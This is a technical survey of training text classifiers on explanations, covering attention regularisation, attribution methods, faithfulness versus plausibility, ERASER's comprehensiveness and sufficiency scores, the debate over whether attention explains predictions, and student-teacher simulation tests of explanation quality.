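# Training models on explanations: does regularising attention toward explanations make them more faithful?

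## Explanations as training data, and three meanings of "faithful"

Supervised learning trains a model on inputs paired with correct outputs, such as a film review with the label "positive" or a photograph with the label "heron". Training on explanations adds to each pair a record of which part of the input justifies the output. For text, the explanation is usually a set of marked words, and for images, a marked region. The training procedure then penalises the model for wrong labels and for giving weight to the wrong parts of the input. Early work, which goes back to 2007, aimed to get more out of each labelled example. Later researchers hoped to stop models from exploiting accidental patterns in their data, and to obtain models whose own explanations people could believe.

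Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to mark the words in a film review that indicate whether someone should see the film. One of their example phrases was "the romance was enchanting". A classifier trained on labels alone receives only the review and the label "positive", which don't show whether "enchanting" or the leading actor's name is the reason for the label. If the actor appears mostly in well-reviewed films, relying on the name may lower the training error about as well as relying on the adjective. The highlight identifies the phrase as the relevant evidence. Suppose the model puts a weight of 0.30 on the name and 0.02 on "enchanting". An explanation loss, which penalises the distance between the model's scores and the highlighted phrase, pushes weight from the name to the phrase,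 while the ordinary loss still pushes the prediction towards "positive". When the scores are attention weights, the procedure is called attention regularisation. At test time the model gets the review without highlights.

The phrase that the annotator marked is a human rationale. Explanations can also come from another model. In teacher-student training, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher gives the review a 0.93 probability of being positive, the student trains towards 0.93. A student trained on explanations also trains towards the teacher's word scores. A human rationale records what ought to decide the label, whereas the teacher's scores are meant to record what did decide the teacher's output. Whether they do so depends on the method used to obtain them.

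### Attention weights and other attribution methods

An attribution method is any procedure that scores how much each word or image region contributed to a prediction. Attention is the cheapest, because the model computes the scores anyway. A text classifier turns each word into a vector and has to combine a variable number of vectors into one. As Serrano and Smith explain in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), an attention layer does this by computing a non-negative weight for every word, with the weights summing to 1, and then adding up the vectors in those proportions:

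$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $s_t$ is a learned relevance score, and $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight. Before the attention layer, an encoder has usually mixed information from the surrounding words, possibly all of them, into $h_t$. So even in a simple classifier, where the final layer receives only $h_\alpha$, $\alpha_t$ may not measure the importance of word $t$ alone. A large weight on "enchanting" is a large weight on whatever the encoder stored at the word's position.

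Gradients take a different route. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the prediction would change if that input changed slightly. Large values pick out sensitive inputs. When the model is very confident, though, all the gradients can be close to zero, including those of the words that made it confident. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deal with this by starting from a blank baseline input $x'$ and averaging the gradient along the straight path to the real input $x$:

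$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline.

LIME, a method from 2016, treats the model as a black box. It deletes random subsets of words, records the prediction each time, and fits a small linear model to the results, whose coefficients become the word scores. The repeated predictions make LIME slow. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured 2.59 seconds per LIME explanation on newsgroup posts and about half a millisecond for a gradient, on the same laptop. The difference hardly matters to someone inspecting one prediction, but LIME is too slow for a training procedure that needs a fresh explanation for every example at every step. This is a large part of why the methods in this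 field supervise attention or gradients.

### Plausibility, faithfulness, fidelity and reliance

An explanation that looks right to a reader may have little to do with how the model works. In the usual definitions, from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper's worst case is a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending. A plausible but unfaithful explanation leads the judge to trust reasoning that the program did not use.

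Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Human judgements measure plausibility instead. As an example, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the more plausible explanations accompany the correct answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. By the same reasoning, an explanation loss that compares a model's scores with human highlights rewards plausibility, and any gain in faithfulness would be a side effect.

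Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the computation and so loses some of it. They wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree, which might vary across tasks or regions of the input.

Work on explanation training also uses "faithful" in two other senses, which this report calls fidelity to the teacher and reliance. Fidelity to the teacher is how closely a student reproduces the teacher's behaviour. The usual measure is simulation accuracy, the share of unseen inputs on which the two give the same output. Reliance is how far a model's predictions depend on a given part of the input, such as the words a person highlighted. Explanation faithfulness, by contrast, is a relation between an explanation and the computation of the model it explains.

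Each can improve without the others. Suppose a student goes from agreeing with its teacher on 88 of 100 unseen reviews to agreeing on 95, because it has learned which actors' names go with the teacher's positive verdicts. Its fidelity has risen, but it relies on "enchanting" no more than before, and its attention map describes its computation no more accurately. Or suppose a researcher leaves a model unchanged and replaces its attention map with a more accurate attribution method. The explanation is now more faithful, but what the model relies on and how often it agrees with any teacher have not changed.

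A faithful explanation can also show that a model relies on the wrong feature. Ross and colleagues added a small grey patch to one corner of each image in the MNIST handwritten digits dataset. The patch's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training and 55 per cent in the test, and the gradients highlighted the patch. The gradients were informative and accurate explanations, and the problem was the network's reliance on the patch.

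Attention regularisation carries the opposite risk, that explanations look better while the model barely changes. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a sentiment classifier to match its top-layer attention to human rationales. Agreement between attention and the rationales, on a ranking score where 100 is perfect, rose from 35.6 to 78.6. For a method that multiplies inputs by their gradients, the score on the same models went from 50.7 to 50.6. The largest change among the attribution methods not used in the loss was from 59.0 to 64.5. If the classifier had switched to relying on the words in the rationales, those other methods should have shown it too.

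### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Testing faithfulness without asking people calls for an experiment on the model. The common one is to delete words and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, turned the practice into a pair of scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$, the class it predicts for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

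$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text with the highlighted words removed. Take a review that the model calls positive with confidence 0.90. Without the highlighted words the confidence drops to 0.40, and on those words alone it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High is good for the first score and low is good for the second, which trips up many readers. Here the model lost more than half its confidence without the words and kept nearly all of it with nothing else.

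A highlight can do well on one score and badly on the other. If the review praises the film in five places and the highlight covers only one, deleting the highlighted phrase might leave the confidence at 0.88, for a comprehensiveness of 0.02, even though that phrase alone would be enough to produce the same prediction.

Attribution methods score every word, but the formulas need a set of words, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and averaged the results. They found the following on film reviews, using a single trained classifier.

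| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human rationales (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched the human highlights best but had the lowest comprehensiveness apart from random scores. LIME matched the highlights barely better than chance but found the words whose removal changed the model's output most. LIME beat attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, while attention beat LIME on human agreement on five. The exceptions were a fact-checking set and a set of sentence pairs for logical inference. So one explanation method can be more plausible but less faithful than another on the same trained model, though this does not always happen.

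What the formulas measure depends on where $r$ comes from. If an attribution method chose the words, the scores test that method's faithfulness. If a person chose them, the scores give some indication of how much the model relies on those words, but they don't test any explanation the model produced. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) applies sufficiency to human rationales. In one of its film-review snippets, the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" got a higher probability of being positive than the complete snippet did. Sufficiency was therefore negative, because the rest of the text had lowered the probability. The paper concludes that the score, when used on human rationales, mostly captures the effect of the unmarked context. Another criticism is that deleting words leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data.

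### From annotator rationales to right reasons

Zaidan and colleagues had used deletion in 2007, as a way to train. For every highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review with the phrase cut out, which they called a contrast example. Their classifier was a support vector machine, a linear model that multiplies a vector of word features $x_i$ by learned weights $w$ and reads the class off the sign of the result. Besides the usual requirement that training reviews fall on the correct side, they asked that

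$$y_i\, w \cdot (x_i - v_{ij}) \ge \mu$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 for the label, $v_{ij}$ is review $i$ without its $j$-th highlighted phrase, and $\mu$ is a margin. (A slack term allowed violations at a cost.) In words, the classifier had to become less sure of itself when the evidence disappeared. This is close to comprehensiveness, imposed as a training constraint.

With 1,600 training reviews, adding rationales raised accuracy on a held-out set of 200 from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. Rationales on only half the training reviews gave 91.7 per cent. Marking rationales roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four annotators timed. The highlights could not replace the full reviews, since a classifier trained on the marked phrases alone did worse than one trained on everything except those phrases. The highlights could also be ambiguous. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous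 flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive label, and another marked part of the same passage as a reason for a negative one.

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the contrast examples with a statistical model of how an annotator who knows the right classifier would choose what to highlight. This makes the highlights evidence about the classifier. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reported that machine-made rationales helped as much as human ones, which raises the question of where the benefit came from.

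In a linear model over word counts, the weight on a word is its contribution to the score, so constraining a phrase's contribution constrains how much the model relies on it. Neural networks have no such weights, so Ross and colleagues constrained the gradient instead. They marked the parts of the input that should be irrelevant, which they knew because they had constructed the test datasets, and penalised the squared gradient there. Requiring large gradients on the relevant parts would have been harder to justify, because gradients ought to be small wherever the model is confident and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. On the doctored digits, penalising the gradient on the corner patch restored test accuracy to 96 per cent, the same as the network reached on ordinary MNIST. In a toy task with two equally valid rules, ordinary training found the same rule every time. Annotating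 50 images, or 0.2 per cent of the data, was enough to make the network learn the other rule, provided that every training batch included some of the annotated images.

The method is based on Ross and colleagues' reasoning that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. For gradients, the premise holds within limits, because a gradient is by definition the model's response to a small change in its input. Many later studies applied the same reasoning to attention weights, whose definition doesn't guarantee that they describe the model's behaviour.

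### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that if attention explains predictions, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions, on classification, question answering and natural language inference.

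Neither condition held consistently. On the IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that does no mixing between words, the correlation rose to about 0.65, which suggests that the mixing lowered it. To test the second condition, they froze the rest of the network and searched, separately for each text, for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small tolerance. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes of diabetic patients, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed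 the output.

Serrano and Smith set a less demanding standard by testing only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, ignoring how those vectors relate to the original words. Deleting the most-attended vector usually had more effect than deleting a random one. But on each of their four datasets, deleting it left their main model's decision unchanged in at least 84 per cent of test documents. Redundancy explains some of this, as when several sentences of a question each show that it is about sport. Their other finding is harder to explain away. In every model with an encoder, deleting vectors in order of their gradients flipped the decision sooner far more often than deleting them in order of attention did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

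Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticised the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and altered them separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words to combine into a single number, so many combinations of weights can be expected to give the same answer, and no trained model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer an explanation without being the only one.

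Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran a fairer version of the test. They trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On IMDb, the copy was faithful to the first model's predictions, with outputs that differed by 0.014 on average, and it scored as well as the original (0.906 against 0.902 on the F1 measure of accuracy). Yet its attention diverged by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum near 0.69. The divergence was smaller than the one Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had achieved, but Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that it should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". On some datasets, they found little reason to ask whether attention explains predictions, because making all attention weights equal barely lowered the model's score (0.960 against 0.964 on a news corpus).

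Their most original experiment resembles teacher-student training. They took a simple network that processes each word in isolation and tried different attention weights in it. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model, and 0.503 with weights from the adversarial copy. The pattern was the same on both film-review datasets, but on a fourth task, distinguishing types of anaemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. Ordinary attention therefore carries information about which words matter for the task, and a second model can use it. This supports using attention as a teaching signal, but it doesn't show whether the weights describe how the recurrent model reached its own predictions, since a good list of relevant words would help the simple network either way.

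Despite their opposing titles, both sides found that very different attention maps can accompany the same predictions. They disagreed about how much that counts against attention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rested mainly on experiments, and the experiments covered recurrent networks far more than the transformers that replaced them. The shared finding is a problem for attention regularisation because a network that can change its attention map and keep its predictions may be able to satisfy a loss on attention without coming to depend on the highlighted words. *Order in the Court* (2021) nonetheless lists guided training among the repairs that the critique inspired, along with sparser attention and corrections for vector size. It also records an objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why anyone should try to make attention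 faithful when other attribution methods already exist.

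## How the attention loss works

Attention regularisation adds one term, the attention loss, to the ordinary training loss. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple version in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs and highlights.

Most of the models in these experiments are transformers such as BERT, which process a text in a stack of layers. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector, and in every layer several attention heads work in parallel to move information between the tokens. BERT's base version has twelve layers with twelve heads each. A head derives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from every token's vector. It weights token $j$ by how well $j$'s key matches the query of token $i$, and adds up the values in those proportions:

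$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. BERT places a classification token at the start of the text, and the classifier computes its prediction from that token's final vector. The loss therefore usually applies to the attention weights from that token to the words.

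### One training step

Suppose the training text is "The star is enchanting again" and the teacher labels it positive. An attribution method gives "enchanting" the highest score, and the procedure highlights it. Highlights can also come from a word list. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) made some of its highlights by marking every word that appeared in a sentiment lexicon.

The procedure next turns the highlight into a target distribution by dividing a total of 1 equally among the highlighted tokens. If only the fourth of five tokens is highlighted, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Pruthi and colleagues give the other tokens a tiny constant $\epsilon$ instead of zero.

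The student then reads the text without the highlight. Say that it gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and its attention over the five words is (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, a_{\text{student}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(a_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, a_{\text{student}}) = \sum_j a_{\text{exp},j} \ln\frac{a_{\text{exp},j}}{a_{\text{student},j}}$$

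The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation relative to the label. Only the highlighted token has a non-zero target, so the divergence is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. The prediction loss is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the total is 1.97.

Pruthi and colleagues print the term with a minus sign, although they say it reduces the divergence. In a loss that training minimises, a minus sign would push the student's attention away from the explanation, so the sign has to be a plus.

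Last comes the update. The attention weights come from scores, or logits, which the exponential formula above turns into proportions. The gradient of the divergence with respect to each logit is the student's weight minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial s_j} = a_{\text{student},j} - a_{\text{exp},j}$$

In the example, the gradient is (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.8, 0.3). Training moves the logits against it, so the logit for "enchanting" rises and the other four fall, with "star" and "again" falling fastest. If the logits moved by exactly this amount, the attention would become roughly (0.08, 0.21, 0.08, 0.42, 0.21) and the divergence would drop from 1.61 to 0.88. In a real network the logits are products of queries and keys, so training instead updates the matrices that produce the queries and keys, along with the layers below, in much smaller steps. The prediction loss also changes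 these parameters at the same time, sometimes in another direction.

Highlighting a whole phrase can lower the attention on its most telling word, because the target gives every highlighted word the same share. For example, the target for each word in "the romance was enchanting", the phrase from Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, is 0.25. If the four words get attention of 0.02, 0.28, 0.02 and 0.58, with 0.10 going to the rest of the review, the divergence is 1.02. The gradient for "enchanting", the most telling word, is 0.58 − 0.25 = 0.33. Because this is positive, the loss would lower the attention on "enchanting" and raise it on "the" and "was". Spreading the same total of 0.90 evenly over the phrase would reduce the divergence to 0.11.

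### Choosing the target and the attention

Pruthi and colleagues highlight the top 10 per cent of tokens, so that every method they compare passes on the same amount of information. In a 200-word review, 20 words each get a target of 0.05, regardless of their original scores. This loss of detail seems to matter little, since using the teacher's entire attention vector instead improved the student's simulation accuracy by 0.9 points with 500 training examples and by 0.1 with 2,000.

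Annotators may disagree about which words belong in a human rationale. If three people mark one word and only one of them marks another, a majority vote keeps only the first word, whereas a union keeps both with equal weight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains on graded targets that preserve the disagreement, which in this case would be 0.75 and 0.25. Some texts have no rationale. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) switches the explanation loss off for posts labelled normal, because annotators marked words only in offensive or hateful posts.

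The attention weights usually come from the last layer, averaged over its heads. Kamp and colleagues chose the last layer because it is closest to the prediction. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) also averages the last layer's attention to train a system that retrieves evidence, but then passes the averaged weights through another softmax, the exponential formula that turns scores into proportions. If the weights already sum to 1, the second softmax flattens them so much that, in a text of 100 tokens, a token that received all the attention would end up with a weight below 0.03.

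Eilertsen and colleagues supervise a single head, the seventh in layer 8, and report similar results for every head and for layers 6 to 11. Muscato and colleagues compare the classification token's attention to each word with the average across all tokens. The average worked better on their English dataset and the classification token's attention on their Portuguese one. Kamp and colleagues expected the loss to suit GPT-type models less well because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

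*X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech study in Hindi, Telugu and English, computes its "attention" instead from the dot product between each word's vector and the classification token's vector. These dot products measure similarity between vectors the network has already computed, and no attention head used them to combine information. Matching them to a rationale therefore gives even less evidence of where the prediction came from.

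Averaging over heads also affects which heads change. If two heads give "enchanting" weights of 0.38 and 0.02, which average to the 0.20 in the worked example, the gradient on the word's logit is −0.59 in the first head and −0.05 in the second. The head that already attends to the word gets most of the correction, and the other can stay nearly unchanged for a long time. Only a perfect match to a single highlighted word would force every head to attend to it fully.

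### The size of lambda

If $\lambda$ is zero, the model trains on labels alone, and if it is very large, the labels have little effect. Published values range from about 0.6 to 10, but they aren't comparable because they multiply distances with different scales. Kamp and colleagues add the two losses without weighting them. *X-MuTeST* weights the explanation loss by $\alpha$ and the prediction loss by $1-\alpha$. Its second training stage replaces the human rationales with targets from the model's own explanations. In that stage, $\alpha$ is 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the language, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1.5 or 2.3.

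Eilertsen and colleagues tried weights for the loss from 0 to 100 on English posts. The correlation between attention and human rationales was −0.08 without the loss, 0.48 with a weight of 0.05, 0.62 with their preferred weight of 10, and 0.65 with 100. The classifier's F1 score stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 at every weight. This may mean that the network can learn to match its attention to the rationales with almost no drop in F1. It could also mean that the network can do this without much change in how it makes its predictions.

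Ferreira and colleagues chose among 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 by looking at the classification loss, which favours settings where the explanation gets in the way least. They also tried replacing $\lambda$ with a constraint:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{exp}}(\theta) \le b$$

To set the bound $b$, they first trained models on the explanation loss alone and recorded how low it went. The constrained training then searches for the best classifier among models whose explanation loss is close to that level. In effect, it raises the weight on the explanation loss for as long as the model violates the bound.

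### Other ways to measure the distance

KL is one of several distances in use. The table shows the gradient that four of them give on the logit of the highlighted word in the five-token example. The last column repeats the calculation with that word's attention at 0.002 and the rest split equally among the other four tokens. Each word in a 500-word review would get 0.002 if the model spread its attention evenly.

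| Distance | Loss at attention 0.2 | Gradient at attention 0.2 | Gradient at attention 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.61 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Binary cross-entropy, averaged over tokens | 0.51 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.32 | −0.064 | −0.0008 |
| Mean squared error | 0.17 | −0.067 | −0.0010 |

KL's gradient is strongest when the student almost ignores the highlighted word. The absolute and squared errors have almost no gradient there, because changing a logit barely changes its softmax weight when that weight is close to zero. The table also shows that a $\lambda$ of 10 isn't necessarily extreme. Eilertsen and colleagues multiply a mean squared error by 10, which at an attention of 0.2 gives a gradient of −0.67, slightly weaker than that of plain KL.

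The weakness of the absolute error can be useful when highlights are unreliable. KL grows without limit as the attention on any highlighted word approaches zero, so one wrongly marked word can dominate the loss. The mean absolute error between two distributions cannot exceed 2 divided by the number of tokens. Joshi and colleagues got their best overall results for sentiment on out-of-domain data with the mean absolute error, though no distance was consistently best for natural language inference. They reason that highlighted words are rarely all equally important, and that strict distances make a model overconfident about which words matter. This explanation is not fully convincing, because they class the mean absolute error itself as strict.

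Binary cross-entropy treats each token as a separate yes-or-no question. It rewards high attention on highlighted tokens and low attention on the others. Kamp and colleagues compare the attention directly with a mask of ones and zeros. Because attention sums to 1, two highlighted words cannot both reach their target of 1, and the loss can never be zero. The best solution is still an even split between them. (As Joshi and colleagues print it, binary cross-entropy lacks the part for unmarked tokens, and for a target of ones and zeros it is then identical to their KL formula.)

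Muscato and colleagues also reverse the KL divergence, putting the student's attention first. This penalises attention outside the highlight, whereas the original direction mainly penalises missing highlighted words. The reversed divergence divides by the target, so it is sensitive to the small constant $\epsilon$. In the five-token example, the divergence is 4.0 when $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$ and 9.5 when $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$.

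The most lenient distance is the order loss, which requires only that every highlighted word get at least as much attention as any unmarked one. "Enchanting" has an attention weight of 0.2 and the highest unmarked word has 0.3, so the loss is $(0.2/0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.11$. The loss falls to zero once "enchanting" matches that word. Joshi and colleagues recommend the order loss for noisy highlights but suspect that a model can learn too little from it, since a tiny lead satisfies it.

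### Rollout and gradient losses

All of these distances work with other scores than the attention of one layer. Attention rollout estimates how much of each input word reaches the output through the whole stack. Each layer also copies every token's vector forward alongside what the heads add, through what engineers call a residual connection. Rollout represents the copying by averaging the attention matrix $A^l$ of layer $l$ with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplies the results across layers:

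$$A_R^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_R^{L} A_R^{L-1} \cdots A_R^{1}$$

Consider a two-layer model. In the upper layer, the classification token gives all its attention to "enchanting". In the lower layer, "enchanting" gives 0.8 of its attention to "star" and 0.2 to itself, while the classification token attends only to itself. Rollout halves each attention weight and adds 0.5 to each token's weight on itself, then multiplies the weights across layers. The classification token therefore gets 0.5 from itself, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from "enchanting" and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from "star". If only "enchanting" is highlighted, the attention matches the highlight perfectly under a loss on the top layer, but not under a loss on rollout.

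Ferreira and colleagues call top-layer attention a local attribution method and rollout a global one, and they show the difference in the gradients. The gradient of a rollout loss has an extra term for each lower layer's attention weights, so the loss acts on those weights directly. A top-layer loss also sends gradients to the lower layers, because the top layer's queries and keys depend on them, but it does not directly constrain where those layers attend.

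Another global option is to multiply inputs by their gradients, which takes every component of the network into account. Joshi and colleagues chose it over integrated gradients because it needs one backward pass instead of many. Training on it still takes more computation than training on attention, because the optimiser has to differentiate the gradients again. Two more complete methods are ALTI, which includes the value vectors and residual connections, and DecompX, which adds the remaining parts of each layer. Ferreira and colleagues used these two only to inspect trained models. On long texts, both methods took too long or ran out of memory on a large graphics card, even with two examples at a time.

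### Aligning questions with passages

In question answering, an explanation can link words that belong together. In one example from Pruthi and colleagues, the question is who plays Mabel's voice on Gravity Falls, and the passage is about the actress Kristen Schaal. The annotation links "mabel" in the question to "Mabel Pines" in the passage, and "gravity falls" to "Gravity Falls". The ordinary loss can only mark all of these words as important, so it doesn't use the links between them.

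The attention alignment loss keeps them. For each linked pair $k$, it takes the average last-layer attention from the question phrase $\phi_k$ to the passage phrase $\pi_k$, and then computes

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\lambda \ln\left(\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{k=1}^{|e|} \alpha_{\text{student}}[\phi_k \to \pi_k]\right)$$

where $|e|$ is the number of pairs. The minus sign is correct here, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. If the two pairs have attention of 0.1 and 0.3, their mean is 0.2 and the loss is again 1.61 for $\lambda = 1$. The formula averages before taking the logarithm, so strong attention for one pair can make up for weak attention for another. KL has no such tolerance for a neglected word.

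### Predicting the explanation instead

Multitask learning leaves attention alone and makes the explanation a second output. Pruthi and colleagues' student predicts the label $y_i$ for each text $x_i$ and also predicts which of its words the explanation $e_i$ highlights:

$$L = -\sum_i \left[\ln p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta) + \ln p(e_i \mid x_i; \phi, \theta)\right]$$

Both tasks share BERT's parameters $\theta$. A linear classifier predicts the label from the classification token. A conditional random field with parameters $\phi$ predicts the highlights. It treats the words as a sequence, so whether it highlights a word depends partly on whether it highlights the neighbouring words.

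Training the student to predict the highlights works even if it has no attention layer, as in a plain recurrent network, and the student can then produce highlights for new texts. But the student has to learn an extra task, which didn't help with 600 film reviews, while the attention loss did. The constraint also differs, because the word vectors must contain enough information to predict the highlights, but the classifier doesn't have to use it. A student could learn to highlight "enchanting" and still base its label on "star".

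Masked rationale prediction, which Eilertsen and colleagues describe as an earlier approach to hate speech detection, trains a model in two stages. The model first sees a text with part of its human rationale hidden and learns to predict the hidden part. It then trains on the labels, starting from the parameters learned in the first stage.

### What the loss leaves free

The transformer's architecture shows which parts an attention loss can leave unchanged. Leaving out normalisation, a layer updates the classification token's vector $x_c$ as follows, before a small feed-forward network transforms the result:

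$$x_c' = x_c + \sum_h W^h \sum_j \alpha^h_{cj}\, v^h_j$$

The sum runs over heads $h$ and tokens $j$, and the matrix $W^h$ maps each head's output back into the token's vector. The attention loss constrains only $\alpha$.

A word's contribution depends on its attention weight multiplied by its value vector. Suppose "enchanting" has a weight of 0.9 and its value adds 0.1 to the score for "positive", while "star" has a weight of 0.1 and its value adds 5. The contributions are then 0.09 and 0.50, so "star" has more than five times the influence of "enchanting" with a ninth of the attention. A loss on top-layer attention sends no gradient to that layer's value matrices, its feed-forward network or the classifier, because none of them affects the attention weights. If all the value vectors are identical, the head's output is the same for any attention weights, and the student could match the highlight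 perfectly without changing its prediction.

The lower layers provide a second way around the loss, because they may already have mixed information about "star" into the vector at "enchanting", as in the rollout example. The residual connection provides a third, because the term $x_c$ carries forward everything the classification token gathered in earlier layers. The decision may therefore be largely settled before the supervised attention is computed. A loss on one head also leaves the other 143 heads in BERT-base without direct supervision. Global losses address some of these problems. Rollout covers the lower layers and gives the residual connections a fixed share, but it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

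A trained model may not take these routes, and only experiments on trained models can show whether it does. Training usually starts from a network in which the vector at "enchanting" still carries much of the information about that word, so shifting attention there sends more of that information to the classifier. If the highlighted words are enough to predict the label, using them may be the easiest way to lower both losses. But when useful evidence lies outside the highlight, the prediction loss rewards any route that keeps that evidence available.

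## Judging explanations by how well they teach a student

A loss that lets a student learn from explanations can also be used to evaluate them. If students learn more from one attribution method's highlights than from another's, the first method's highlights presumably contain useful information that the second's lack. Pruthi and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2020 and published the final version in 2022. They wanted a score that didn't depend on how convincing the highlights looked, and that a method couldn't raise just by giving away the answer.

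The motivating example is graduate admissions. An applicant can learn to predict a committee's decisions by studying past applications and their outcomes. If the committee had also given its reasons for each decision, the applicant should predict better, and the size of the improvement measures how useful the reasons are. A generic reason, such as having received too many applications, would not help.

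### The test

The teacher $f_T$ labels $n$ texts, and the students train on these labels instead of the true ones. One student gets the texts and labels, $\hat D$. A second student of the same design also gets the teacher's explanation $e_i$ of each label:

$$\hat D = \{(x_i, \hat y_i)\}, \qquad \hat E = \{(x_i, e_i, \hat y_i)\}, \qquad \hat y_i = f_T(x_i)$$

Both students then read new texts without explanations. The value of the explanations is the difference in simulation accuracy, $A$, between the two students:

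$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big], \qquad \text{value} = A(f_{S,\hat E}, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat D}, f_T)$$

If the first student agrees with the teacher on 915 of 1,000 new reviews and the second on 939, the explanations raised agreement by 2.4 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so when the teacher labels a positive review negative, the student must also label it negative to count as agreeing.

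The second student learns from the explanations through the attention loss or multitask learning. The result therefore depends on the student, the loss and the number of examples, and Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several of each. They also note that an "explanation" listing all of the teacher's weights would let the student copy the teacher perfectly, so they admit only explanations that a person could read, such as highlighted words, and include students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

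### Why the student gets no explanations at test time

A student who sees explanations at test time may be able to read the teacher's answer from them. Suppose a method highlights the first tenth of a review whenever the teacher's output is positive and the second tenth whenever it is negative, regardless of the words there. The student could match the teacher every time by checking whether the first word is highlighted. Genuine explanations can also reveal the answer. A highlight on "dreadfully boring" suggests a negative verdict whether or not the phrase led the teacher to it.

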